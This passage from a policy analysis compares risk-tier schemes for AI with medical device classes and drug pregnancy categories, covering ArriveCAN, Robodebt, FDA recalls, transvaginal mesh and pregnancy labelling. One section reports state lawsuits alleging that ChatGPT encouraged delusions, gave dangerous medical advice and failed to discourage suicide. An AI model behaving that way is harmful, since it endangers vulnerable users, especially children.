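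How much harm this did is unclear. Global News' *Experts warn ArriveCAN app could be violating constitutionally protected rights* (2022) reports that nobody knows how many people obeyed. If a tenth had stayed home for the full 14 days, they would have lost about 14,000 days in total.

The assessment appears not to have covered the faulty function. It was about scanning documents, while the fault was in how the app saved forms and set a traveller's status. The agency did mention quarantine requirements in its reasoning, but its example was a scan that fails before an officer looks at the traveller, whereas the harmful error occurred where no officer would see it.

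The assessment was unclear even about who made decisions. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, pointed out to Global News that one answer allowed for decisions "without direct human involvement" while another described the app as only assisting people. A reviewer who asked which answer was true might have discovered the automatic messages.

No one reassessed the app after major changes either, according to a witness whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca. The witness knew of only one assessment, done a year and a half after launch, although government policy called for one at the start and after each significant update. The border agency released 177 versions of the app in two and a half years. Fully assessing each version would have been absurd, but a short check of whether an update changed the messages people receive would have been reasonable.

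ArriveCAN was already supposed to leave the final decision to a human, as Level III requires, so the case does not show that it belonged in Level III. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended more specifically that no harmful action should start until a person has actively confirmed it, which would have stopped the messages at any level. The case is therefore better evidence of poor coverage than of a wrong score. Recording it as a Level II failure would be a mistake, because nobody had rated the function involved.

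### Scoring Robodebt: an exercise

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a simple program can do. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to claim back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor lawful.

The main error was averaging income over the whole year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits in the second half. The program would average their income to $1,000 a fortnight, and treat that amount as undeclared earnings for the fortnights when they had truthfully reported no income. People had to prove that the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

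Some schemes would never have assessed a program like Robodebt. For example, the Dutch audit of government AI left out simple rule-based software. Canada's directive covers automated decisions whether or not they use machine learning, so its questionnaire is a better test. Nobody ever scored Robodebt on it, so what follows is hypothetical.

The exercise starts from Employment and Social Development Canada's real assessment of the employment insurance model, which scored 30 of 126 points on an earlier version of the form. It keeps the model's data score because Robodebt also used personal information from several sources to make decisions about benefits. It keeps the zero for the algorithm because averaging is neither secret nor hard to explain. Only the answers about the project and its impact change.

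| Answers for Robodebt | Points | Share of maximum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as for the employment insurance model | 30 | 24% | I |
| The most serious answer to every impact question | 63 | 50% | II |
| The most serious answer to every project question as well | 88 | 70% | III |

The score in the first row is slightly too low because Robodebt was more automated than the Canadian model, and two or three more points would bring it to Level II. The same program could still land in any of three levels, depending on how its team judged the context and the severity. A team that expected to recover real debts from overpaid people would probably have chosen mild answers. The exercise also relies on hindsight the team would not have had.

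The second row is the most worrying. Even under the harshest possible view of its impact, the system would score exactly at the top of Level II, where software may still make the final decision. One more point, perhaps for admitting that the clients were vulnerable, would have moved it to Level III.

A simple program also tends to score lower, because a program that anyone can explain earns few of the points for the algorithm questions. Those questions were worth 5% of the points in that version and are worth 9% now. Being easy to explain doesn't make the mistake any smaller, though it does help people find it.

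The current questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has a section on the project's authority, which is relevant because Robodebt was unlawful. But a team that wrongly believed it had legal authority would answer that section incorrectly. Legal advice is one of the few Canadian safeguards that apply at every level, so the protection most relevant to Robodebt wouldn't have depended on its score.

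### ChatGPT and tiers based on use

Most tier schemes rate a system by its intended use, which is difficult for a product that people use for almost anything. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. Their examples include chatbots that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The complaints also cover poor tax advice and the collection of children's data.

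Florida had filed a similar suit in June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Private plaintiffs filed five more suits in the same week as the eight states. The group behind four of those five had already filed a dozen. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

These are allegations, and the number of suits is a poor measure of how well founded they are. The eight states coordinated their actions, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. An incident database that recorded each suit separately would count much of the evidence eight times.

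If even some of the allegations are true, they are a problem for tiers based on use. Under the EU's AI Act, a chatbot for general conversation may stay out of the high-risk class, although the company must tell people they are talking to an AI. At the Act's lowest level, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers merely encourage voluntary codes of conduct. The Act also has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind such products, so the maker of a chatbot in a light tier may still face regulation.

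Total harm depends as much on the number of users as on the kind of use. If one user in a million came to serious harm, a chatbot with a billion users would seriously harm 1,000 people. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected 5% of 10,000 applicants would harm 500, most of them less severely. The hiring tool would be in the higher tier, and it would be far more dangerous to each person it assessed. A regulator who wanted the tier to also reflect total harm would have to ask how many people use the product, and ask again as that number grows.

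## What medical device classes show

Nobody has yet sorted AI systems into tiers before use and then compared the harm caused by each tier, but US regulators have put medical devices into risk classes since 1976. Companies must report deaths and injuries linked to their devices, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps public records of these reports and of recalls. Researchers have used these records to check whether the devices that get the strictest review go wrong most often.

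### How expert panels sorted the devices

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 created three classes of device that differ in the controls they need, according to FDA's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2018). Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need only general controls, which include registration, record-keeping and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, also need special controls written for that kind of device, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III devices, such as implantable pacemakers, normally need full approval before sale.

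The law required three steps to classify devices already on sale in 1976, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2014). A panel of experts recommended a class, the FDA published the recommendation with a proposed regulation and invited comments, and then it issued a final regulation. The panels considered generic types of device, not individual products. A type covers devices that don't differ significantly in purpose, design, materials or anything else that affects safety, so all wheelchairs of the same type get the same class, whoever makes them.

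Any device that wasn't on sale before the 1976 law automatically starts in Class III, the highest class. It stays there unless the FDA reclassifies it, finds it equivalent to a device that doesn't need full approval, or grants a "De Novo" request. FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) sets out the De Novo procedure, which puts a new type of device into Class I or II. Makers of later devices can then claim equivalence to it.

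A device company that wants a lower class has to supply any missing information, whereas a team completing Canada's AI questionnaire can benefit from not having it.

The panels left some device types unclassified. At one meeting, the FDA asked experts about ten types that had been on sale since before 1976 and still had no class.

### The FDA's own questionnaire

Panel members, and companies petitioning to change a device's class, used to fill in FDA's *General Device Classification Questionnaire*, known as Form 3429. Its first six questions led to a class:

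1. Is the device life-sustaining or life-supporting?
2. Is its use of substantial importance in preventing damage to health?
3. Does it present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury?
4. Is the answer to any of the first three "yes"? If so, skip to question 6.
5. Is there enough information to show that general controls are sufficient? If so, choose Class I.
6. Is there enough information to establish special controls? If so, choose Class II. If not, choose Class III.

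A "yes" to a danger question rules out Class I but doesn't automatically put a device in Class III. A life-supporting device can go into Class II if experts know enough to write special controls for it. Some commenters on the 2018 rule doubted that this was lawful, and the FDA replied that it was. Device classes therefore depend on both how great a danger is and how well people can control it. An AI scheme could use a question like the sixth, because a reviewer can more easily check whether a proven safeguard exists than whether an effect is "moderate".

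The form's logic was also flawed. A device could get a "no" to all three danger questions and still end up in Class III, alongside pacemakers, if nobody had enough information to answer "yes" to questions 5 or 6. Yet when the FDA decides a class, the law reserves Class III for devices that meet at least one of the three danger criteria. A panel could ignore such a result because the form produced only a recommendation, but software that calculates a tier automatically would apply it.

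The FDA proposed dropping the form in 2014, and its rule took effect in March 2019. The agency said that everyone's time was better spent on the detailed evidence about a device than on a summary. The time needed to fill out the form can't have been the main reason, because the form took one or two hours, while the FDA estimated 497 hours for a petition's supporting data and expected six petitions a year. Several commenters agreed that the form was inadequate, but they wanted the FDA to improve it because it gave panels a common framework.

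The FDA's case rested on efficiency, so it suggests only that a form adds little for experts who already have the full evidence. It isn't evidence that the questionnaire put devices in the wrong class. Most AI teams have neither a panel nor 497 hours' worth of data, so the form may be their whole assessment.

### What companies still decide for themselves

When a regulator classifies types of device instead of individual products, companies lose the easiest way to slant their answers. A company can't move its pacemaker into Class II by describing the effect of a failure as "moderate", because the FDA has already set the class for all pacemakers of that type. Competing devices of the same type also get the same class, which no AI questionnaire can guarantee.

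The company still has to say which type its product belongs to, based on the intended use it claims. The FDA can reject that claim if it reviews the product before sale. But about two-thirds of newly marketed devices are exempt from formal review, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012). For those devices, the company makes the first decision alone, much as a Canadian department does at Level I.

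European companies classify each product themselves by applying legal rules. An outside organisation, called a notified body, then checks products above the lowest class. As with Canada's peer review, a product wrongly placed in the lowest class may never reach a reviewer.

### Two kinds of review

Most companies that need the FDA's permission to sell a medical device get it in one of two ways. The lighter review, called 510(k), requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective, and any difference in technology must not raise different safety questions. Companies often rely on laboratory tests to show this. The stricter review, premarket approval, requires evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective,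 usually from a clinical trial.

| Class | Usual review | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| I | None | Some types need 510(k) clearance |
| II | 510(k) clearance | Some types are exempt |
| III | Premarket approval | Types on sale before 1976 can use 510(k) until the FDA requires approval |

The exception for Class III is large. According to a government audit summarised by Kramer and colleagues, the FDA cleared 228 submissions for Class III devices through the lighter 510(k) review from 2003 to 2007. Over the same period, it approved about 169 of 217 original applications through the stricter review meant for these devices.

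Regulators can also approve devices on modest evidence. Kramer and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 studies supporting 78 cardiovascular devices that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2007. Only 27% of the studies were randomised, and about two-thirds of the applications relied on a single study.

### Which devices companies recalled

The FDA grades recalls in the opposite order from devices, so a Class I recall is the most serious. Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) looked up how the devices in the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. According to Kramer and colleagues, 80 (71%) had 510(k) clearance and another eight (7%) had been exempt from review.

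*Medical Device Regulation*, a commentary in *PLoS Medicine*, adds the cleared and exempt devices together and describes 78% of the recalled devices as either exempt or not considered high-risk at approval. This confuses the type of review with the risk class, since 13 of the 80 cleared devices were in Class III, the highest-risk class. At most 100 of the 113 recalled devices were in lower classes, and 75 (66%) were known to be both in a lower class and either cleared or exempt.

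Even a 66% share doesn't show that the lighter review is more dangerous, because far more devices go through it. To compare recall rates, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) started with 28,556 devices that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017 and followed them to the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
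| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a most serious recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of a most serious recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Dubin and colleagues found that, after adjusting for time on the market, approved devices had 2.7 times the recall rate of cleared devices and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls. The many heart devices among the approved ones don't explain the whole gap. Among cardiovascular devices alone, 9.6% of approved devices had a recall of the most serious kind, compared with 1.8% of cleared devices.

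The stricter review therefore seems to go to riskier devices, but it covers few of those that fail badly. If premarket approval is treated as the top tier, it captures only 16 of the 232 devices with a most serious recall (a sensitivity of 6.9%), and the other 216 came through the lighter review. Of the devices with premarket approval, 5.2% had such a recall (the precision). Both figures are still about six times what chance would produce, because only 1.1% of all the devices had premarket approval.

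The comparison also depends on what counts as a device. A company that significantly changes a cleared device needs a new clearance, which adds a device to the count. If the device was approved, the company files a supplement instead, which adds nothing to the count, but any resulting recall goes on the original device's record. Dubin and colleagues cite studies in which the median number of supplements ranged from 6.5 to 50 per device.

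If each of the 310 approved devices had ten supplements and every version counted separately, there would be 3,410 devices. The 16 with a recall of the most serious kind would then be 0.5% of the total, below the 0.8% for cleared devices. An earlier study by Somberg and colleagues, which probably counted supplements, put the figure at 0.45% and found cleared devices riskier. Counting no supplements makes approved devices look riskier than they are, but counting every supplement as a new device overcounts them, because many only change a label or make a small modification.

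Changes to a device may add risk. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* reports that each additional supplement per year (a request to modify an approved device) was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. An evaluator of AI systems would also have to decide whether to count models or versions, since a model may change every month under one name.

### Clues that the class leaves out

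The paperwork for a 510(k) clearance can help predict a recall. In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart and colleagues (2023) used software to extract the predicates from public documents for 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of these devices (11.4%) had been recalled at one of the two more serious grades.

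Devices whose predicates had three or more recalls in progress had a recall rate 9.3 percentage points higher than those whose predicates had none. This is a strong warning sign, but only about 280 devices (0.8%) had it, so it would account for about 26 extra recalls out of 4,007. A regulator could use it to pick devices for closer review but would still miss nearly all the recalls.

Recall rates also vary between medical fields, even among devices that go through the same type of review. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found that 6.2% of plastic surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 were recalled, compared with 11.4% of other cleared devices. A device's class or type of review is a crude measure of risk if it doesn't reflect a difference this large.

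British data allow a more direct comparison of the classes, but only among recalled devices. In *Medical-device recalls in the UK and the device-regulation process*, Heneghan, Thompson and colleagues (2011) judged how dangerous each recalled device's fault was. The classes tracked severity, but imperfectly. The fault had a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death in 88% of the recalled devices in the highest-risk class and 34% of those in the lowest. Converting these shares into rates of harm would require knowing how many devices of each class were in use.

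### Why recalls are a poor measure of harm

A recall is a decision to act on a fault, and one recall can cover a few units or millions. The choice of which recalls to count can also change which devices look riskier. In Dubin and colleagues' data, companies recalled 16.1% of radiology devices and 10.6% of anaesthesia devices, so radiology looks riskier when all recalls are counted. But 3.5% of anaesthesia devices had a recall in the most serious category, compared with 0.2% of radiology devices, which makes anaesthesia about 20 times as risky by that measure.

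Approved devices also undergo studies and surveillance more often after they go on sale, so their faults are more likely to be found. This could explain part of the sevenfold gap in the most serious recalls. But the stricter review could also prevent some failures, in which case the recall rate would understate the risk those devices carried before review.

A recall may be a sign that a company is protecting patients. A company that withdraws 100 pumps after the alarm on one fails has protected patients better than a company that leaves 10,000 faulty pumps in hospitals, but only the first company's pump adds to the recall rate. An AI scheme that counted withdrawn systems as failures would have the same problem.

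### Mislabelled, late and hidden reports

Many recalls start with reports of harm, which go into an FDA database called MAUDE. Manufacturers file over 95% of these reports (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Whoever files a report labels it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else.

Lalani and colleagues (*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration*, 2021) searched reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient died" and read a sample by hand. They estimated that about 31,600 reports described a death but had a different label. Another 151,145 had the death label, so about 17% of death reports were in the wrong category.

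The label matters because reports labeled as deaths are the only ones the FDA routinely reviews in full. The device may not have caused these deaths, but the FDA requires the death label whenever a device may have contributed or the cause is unknown, so a company's doubts about the cause aren't a good reason to choose a milder label.

Many reports also arrive after the 30 days that manufacturers normally have to file them. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a 2025 study of 4.4 million reports that the FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022.

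| When the report arrived | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group says manufacturers failed to submit over 1.2 million reports on time, but that total includes reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been submitted on time. About 600,000 were late according to the manufacturers' own dates.

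Late reports were more common for riskier devices. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those for Class III devices were late, compared with 6.9% for Class I devices. An evaluator who compared the classes too soon would miss more of the harm in Class III, which would make the classes look less valid than they are. However, three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports, so a few products may explain much of the difference.

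One manufacturer said that its late reports came from a review of old service records, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). If so, the search made the company look worse than one that never searched. A regulator should treat a late report more leniently than an unreported event it has to discover itself.

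From 1999, the FDA also let certain manufacturers send summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports, and it left the summaries out of its public database. This saved staff from reading thousands of near-identical reports, but it misled doctors who searched the database. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went through the summary programme. Kaiser Health News reported this in 2019, and the FDA then ended the programme and released millions of the old reports.

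### How devices inherit a class, or avoid one

A device can inherit its predicate's faults as well as its class. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined cleared devices that had a recall of the most serious grade from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a recall of the same grade. In a matched comparison, devices based on such predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a recall of that grade.

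The rules allow companies to use recalled devices as predicates. A complete ban would be crude, because a recall may concern one bad batch rather than the design. A more sensible rule would require the company to show that it had removed the fault.

Small differences can also add up when each device is judged equivalent to the one before it, so a later device may have little in common with the first. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 traced back to devices that didn't use AI. A claim that an AI system is "like" one already assessed would need checking against the original assessment.

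Companies can avoid the classes altogether by changing what they claim a product is for. Since 2016, US law has excluded software for a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, as long as it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A wristband sold to detect high blood pressure is a medical device, but the same wristband sold to track fitness may not be.

In July 2025 the FDA warned the wristband maker Whoop that its blood pressure feature was a medical device, while Whoop maintained that it was for wellness. The FDA's January 2026 guidance gave companies more room to offer such readings as wellness features if they make no medical claims. Someone with high blood pressure may still rely on a reassuring reading, even if the company says the feature is only for wellness.

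### Transvaginal mesh

Surgical mesh shows how a device's class can carry over to a new use without new evidence of safety. Surgeons used mesh in hernia repairs before the 1976 law, and the FDA placed it in Class II. Companies later sold mesh for prolapse, a condition in which pelvic organs drop out of place, and surgeons implanted it through the vagina to hold the organs up.

| Year | What happened |
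|---|---|
| 2002 | The FDA cleared the first mesh specifically for this use, through 510(k) |
| 2008 | It warned doctors after more than 1,000 reports of complications from mesh for prolapse and incontinence |
| 2011 | It said that serious complications were not rare, and an expert panel favoured Class III |
| 2012 | It ordered manufacturers to study the safety of their products, and many stopped selling them |
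| 2016 | It moved the mesh to Class III and gave companies 30 months to apply for approval |
| 2019 | It ordered the last two manufacturers to stop sales |

The FDA moved the mesh to Class III 14 years after the first clearance, and sales ended three years later. The number of reports gave little idea of the scale of harm. From 2008 to 2010 the FDA received 1,503 reports about mesh for prolapse. It estimated that surgeons did about 75,000 of these operations in 2010, and published studies suggested that the mesh eroded through the tissue in about 10% of patients within a year. If surgeons did as many in each of the three years, about 22,500 women would have had this complication, 15 times the number of reports.

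Some signs of danger were available before 2002. The FDA had cleared a mesh sling for incontinence in 1996 as equivalent to earlier mesh, and its manufacturer recalled it in 1999. More importantly, vaginal tissue differs from the abdominal wall, so years of hernia repairs couldn't show that mesh was safe in vaginal tissue. The "surgical mesh" type was too broad to distinguish between the two.

The FDA eventually reclassified one use of the mesh instead of the material itself. Mesh implanted through the abdomen to treat prolapse stayed in Class II, as did slings for incontinence. An AI regulator could likewise move one use of a general-purpose model to a higher tier and leave its other uses where they are.

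The higher class mattered because it required better evidence. To keep the mesh on sale, companies had to prove to the FDA that it worked better than surgery without mesh, and the FDA concluded that they hadn't supplied any such proof. The FDA could have required this proof before the first operation.

Mesh would also distort a study that used today's classes. Researchers would find a dangerous product in Class III and count it as correctly classified, although it was in Class II when it injured most of these patients.

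### How Europe and the US classify medical software

The EU sorts medical devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11 of its 2017 device regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment goes in Class IIa. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious decline in health or to surgery, and to III if they could lead to death or an irreversible decline in health. Separate provisions cover software that monitors the body, and other software goes in Class I.

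Under Rule 11, one possible grave harm can set a minimum class, however unlikely that harm is. Software that helps a doctor assess a mole could contribute to a missed cancer and a death, so a literal reading would put it in Class III. EU guidance softens this by making the class depend on the patient's condition and how much the software contributes to the decision, but two companies could still disagree about both.

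In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would change Rule 11 and allow more software into lower classes. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal, and the 2017 wording applies until a revision takes effect. One route into the AI Act's high-risk category depends on whether a product needs an outside check, and a lower class can remove that need.

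In the US, the first issue is whether software is a device. The law excludes some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation, among other conditions. In January 2026 guidance, the FDA relaxed how it applies these conditions, for example to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

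Like the "principal basis" test for US government AI, this exclusion depends partly on whether a person can check the software, but a doctor with four minutes per patient may not check it. The device reporting rules also don't cover software outside the definition of a device, so its failures may never appear in MAUDE.

FDA guidance also covers AI models that change after clearance. A company can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. An AI questionnaire could include a similar plan, so that updates would still be checked without a full reassessment each time.

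### What has happened to AI devices

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 AI devices. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), and half of those recalls came within about 1.2 years of the FDA's decision. The rate is lower than the 11.4% that Everhart and colleagues found for cleared devices in general, but many AI devices are newer and have had less time to fail. Companies can also fix some software faults with updates that they don't label as recalls.

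Most of the recalled AI devices were for radiology, where Dubin and colleagues found many recalls but few of the most serious kind. This is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is in other fields, such as intensive care.

Weak evidence before sale may be part of the problem. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported study of clinical performance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* likewise found that recalls came early and mostly involved products without clinical validation. A fair test would compare recalled devices with similar ones that stayed on the market, because those may lack studies too. The same research found more recalls among publicly traded companies, which might reflect pressure to launch quickly or better detection of faults in widely used products.

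Reports of harm from AI devices are harder to interpret. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that 91% of the reports were labeled as malfunctions and only two as deaths. Both deaths involved users of a blood glucose monitor, and according to both reports, the device was not responsible. The death label overstated the harm here, and Lalani and colleagues found deaths filed under other labels, so researchers have to read the descriptions before counting harms.

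The labels can also miss what is distinctive about AI. Researchers for *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* had to find reports by searching for manufacturer and device names, and could then sort the problems into 27 broad categories, one of which covers software. That category could include both a crash and a confident but wrong diagnosis. If an AI tool misses a tumour, the doctor may never learn of the error or may think it was their own, and then nobody files a report.

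### What AI schemes could borrow

The most useful idea to borrow is a central panel that classifies common types of system. Many agencies use AI to screen job applicants, sort benefit claims or summarise documents. A panel could set a minimum tier for each of these uses after a public hearing, and teams would need the full questionnaire only for unusual systems or features that might justify a higher tier. This would reduce disagreement and shading, although the types would have to be narrow enough to avoid the mistake the FDA made with mesh.

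An AI scheme also needs a way to connect each assessment to later harm. Dubin and colleagues could follow 28,556 devices because each had a number that linked its clearance or approval to its recalls. Canada could give every system in its AI register a permanent number and use it on assessments, complaints and incident reports. Reporting duties would have to apply at every level, as they do for all three device classes. A regulator would also need the power to raise a system's level or stop its use.

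Even with these changes, AI systems would be harder to sort by risk than medical devices. A pacemaker does much the same thing in every hospital, but the effect of a benefits model depends on which claims an office gives it and whether staff check the results. Two systems of the same type could therefore carry very different risks. There are also far fewer government AI systems than FDA-regulated devices, so governments would take much longer to learn whether a type was in the wrong tier.

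Harm is also easier to notice with devices. A woman with eroded mesh is in pain, and a surgeon can find the cause. Someone whose benefit payment is slightly too low may never suspect an error, so a government would need to spot-check decisions as well as collect reports of harm.

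## What drug risk categories show

Device classes carry some information about risk, since devices that go through the strictest review fail more often than others. Two ways of sorting drugs are much less informative. From 1979, the FDA gave most prescription drugs a letter category for use in pregnancy, and in 2015 it began replacing the letters with written summaries. Lawmakers and officials put drugs such as heroin and cannabis into legal classes, which determine how tightly the law controls them.

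### What the five pregnancy letters meant

The table gives the tests for each letter from FDA's *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2008), in which the agency proposed abolishing the letters. "Good studies" means what the rules called adequate and well-controlled studies.

| Letter | Evidence about harm to the fetus | Role of the drug's benefit |
|---|---|---|
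| A | Good studies in pregnant women found no risk | None |
| B | Animal studies found no harm and there are no good studies in women, or animal studies found harm but good studies in women did not | None |
| C | Animal studies found harm and there are no good studies in humans | Benefit may justify the risk |
| C | Nobody has done animal studies or good human studies | None |
| D | Evidence of risk in humans | Benefit may justify the risk |
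| X | Abnormalities in animals or humans, or reports of harm from patients | Risk clearly outweighs any benefit |

A doctor who saw only the letter C couldn't tell whether researchers had found birth defects in rats or had never tested for them. More than 60% of the products with a letter were in category C. The text under the letter separated the two cases, but many people didn't read it. *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2014), the FDA's final rule, describes interviews with 54 health care providers that the agency commissioned in 2009. Many of them relied on the letter almost to the exclusion of the rest of the label. They often looked up the letter in another source and never opened the label.

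Drugs in D and X differed mostly in their benefits. Suppose two drugs each cause a serious birth defect in 5% of exposed pregnancies, and one prevents epileptic seizures while the other clears up mild acne. The seizure drug would be in D and the acne drug in X, although the danger to the fetus is the same. A drug could also be placed in X based on animal studies alone, so the evidence that it harms humans could be weaker than for a drug in D.

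Including the benefit made some sense for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe, but none for a woman who had taken the acne drug before she knew she was pregnant. About half of pregnancies are unplanned, and participants at a 1997 FDA hearing said that doctors and patients often have to decide whether to end a pregnancy after an accidental exposure. By then the drug's benefit is irrelevant, and the woman needs to know only how likely the harm is. A letter that seemed to mean the highest danger could badly mislead her about that likelihood.

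Participants at the hearing told the FDA that the letters gave the false impression that risk rose steadily from A to X, and that drugs with the same letter were about equally risky. A single letter could cover harms that differed in severity, frequency and type, and the letters left out the dose and the stage of pregnancy.

Overstating a drug's risk can also hurt the people the category is meant to protect. The FDA noted that leaving a pregnant woman's illness untreated is often riskier for the fetus than the drug would be.

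### The same drug in three countries

In 1978, a year before the US, Sweden introduced the first system for classifying drugs by their risk during pregnancy. Australia also has its own. *Risk Classification Systems for Drug Use During Pregnancy* (Addis, Sharabi and Bonati, 2000) compared the three systems. Of the 236 drugs that appeared in all three, only 61 (26%) were in the same category in each.

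Much of the mismatch comes from the definitions, so three regulators could agree about a drug and still give it different letters. The Swedish category A includes drugs that women have used extensively, according to *Drugs during pregnancy* (1996), while the American A required good studies. In Australia, C is for drugs that have harmed, or are suspected of harming, a fetus or newborn without causing malformations, and the effects may be reversible (UNSW Embryology's *Drug Fetal Risk Categories*). In the American system, a drug could be in C because nobody had studied it.

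Addis and colleagues examined the research on drugs that the FDA had put in category X and found that a drug's category depended on how each regulator had handled the published studies, as well as on its definitions. The 26% figure doesn't separate these two causes, so it can't show how often the regulators disagreed about the danger. It is still a good reason not to compare tiers across countries by name, since a "high-risk" system in the EU and a Level III system in Canada may have little in common.

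### How long a risk stays unknown

Lo and Friedman (2002), in *Teratogenicity of recently introduced medications in human pregnancy*, checked 468 drugs that the FDA had approved from 1980 to 2000 against TERIS, a database in which specialists rate the risk of birth defects. The specialists had rated the risk "undetermined" for 91.2% of the drugs.

Lo and Friedman also compared the TERIS ratings with the FDA letters for the 163 drugs that had both. Agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.08). Some disagreement was to be expected, because TERIS rates only risk, while the letters also reflected benefit. But a doctor who used the letter as a guide to risk would have learned almost nothing about how risky the specialists thought a drug was.

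These gaps mostly persisted over time. The share of drugs with undetermined risk was highest among those that had been on the market longest, for 15 to 20 years. In *Evolving knowledge of the teratogenicity of medications in human pregnancy*, Adam, Polifka and Friedman (2011) reviewed the same 468 drugs about ten years later and found that only 23 (5%) had moved by a full risk category or more. Drugs that started as undetermined took an average of 27 years to get a more precise rating. Of 172 drugs approved from 2000 to 2010, 168 had undetermined risk and 126 had no data at all.

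The main reason is that companies seldom test drugs on pregnant women before approval. Evidence has to come from women who take the drug afterwards, and even decades of sales won't provide it unless someone collects it. Adam and colleagues found that the revised ratings were based on sources such as pregnancy registries, linked medical records and large studies of babies with birth defects.

If nine drugs in ten have an unknown risk, any scheme with only low, medium and high categories has to classify most drugs without good evidence. The FDA put many of them in category C. Canada's AI questionnaire instead tells teams to choose the lowest-scoring answer if they don't know. In both cases, readers can't tell from the result whether the risk was measured or unknown.

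### Did written summaries work better?

Since June 2015, companies seeking approval for a new drug have had to describe its pregnancy risks in words. The summary starts with the usual rates of birth defects and miscarriage, for comparison. It then covers evidence from humans, animals and the way the drug works, in that order. If there are no human or animal data, the company must say so. Companies must also update the label when new information makes it inaccurate, and list any registry tracking pregnant women who take the drug.

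The FDA tested several alternative category systems on drugs whose risks it already knew, and none separated the risks reliably. Its 2008 proposal included standard phrases such as "low", "moderate" and "high" likelihood of harm, but the agency dropped them because they had the same limitations as the letters, according to FDA's *questions and answers pregnancy and lactation labeling rule*. Of the comments on abolishing the letters, 11 supported it and 16 asked the FDA to keep them or replace them with another standard scheme.

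There is little evidence that the summaries have led to better decisions. The FDA estimated that the change would cost $67 million to $78 million over ten years, but it couldn't quantify the benefits because it didn't know how better labels would affect prescribing or patients' health. Doctors in its early focus groups preferred the new format, but that doesn't show they would prescribe better with it.

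The summaries can't be more informative than the research behind them. *Evaluation of Drug Labels Following the 2015 Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule* (Byrne, Saucedo and Spong, 2020) covers the labels of 290 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019. Only 31 labels (10.7%) had any human data on pregnancy, though a few of the drugs were for conditions that only men get. The amount of pregnancy data didn't rise substantially after the rule took effect.

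Older labels were also slow to change. Every drug submitted after the rule took effect had a label in the new format, but 45 of the 138 drugs from the preceding years missed the June 2019 deadline, and 26 still had old labels six months later. For drugs approved before mid-2001, companies only had to delete the category letter, so some of those labels lost it without gaining a summary in the new format.

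People have continued to use categories. Most of the community pharmacists interviewed for *Medications and pregnancy* wanted to keep the letters, either alone or with a written description. In 2026, *Prescribed medicines among pregnant women attending health facilities in Eritrea* still used the old letters to judge prescriptions, and also sorted the new summaries into three tiers of its own: safe, cautious and contraindicated.

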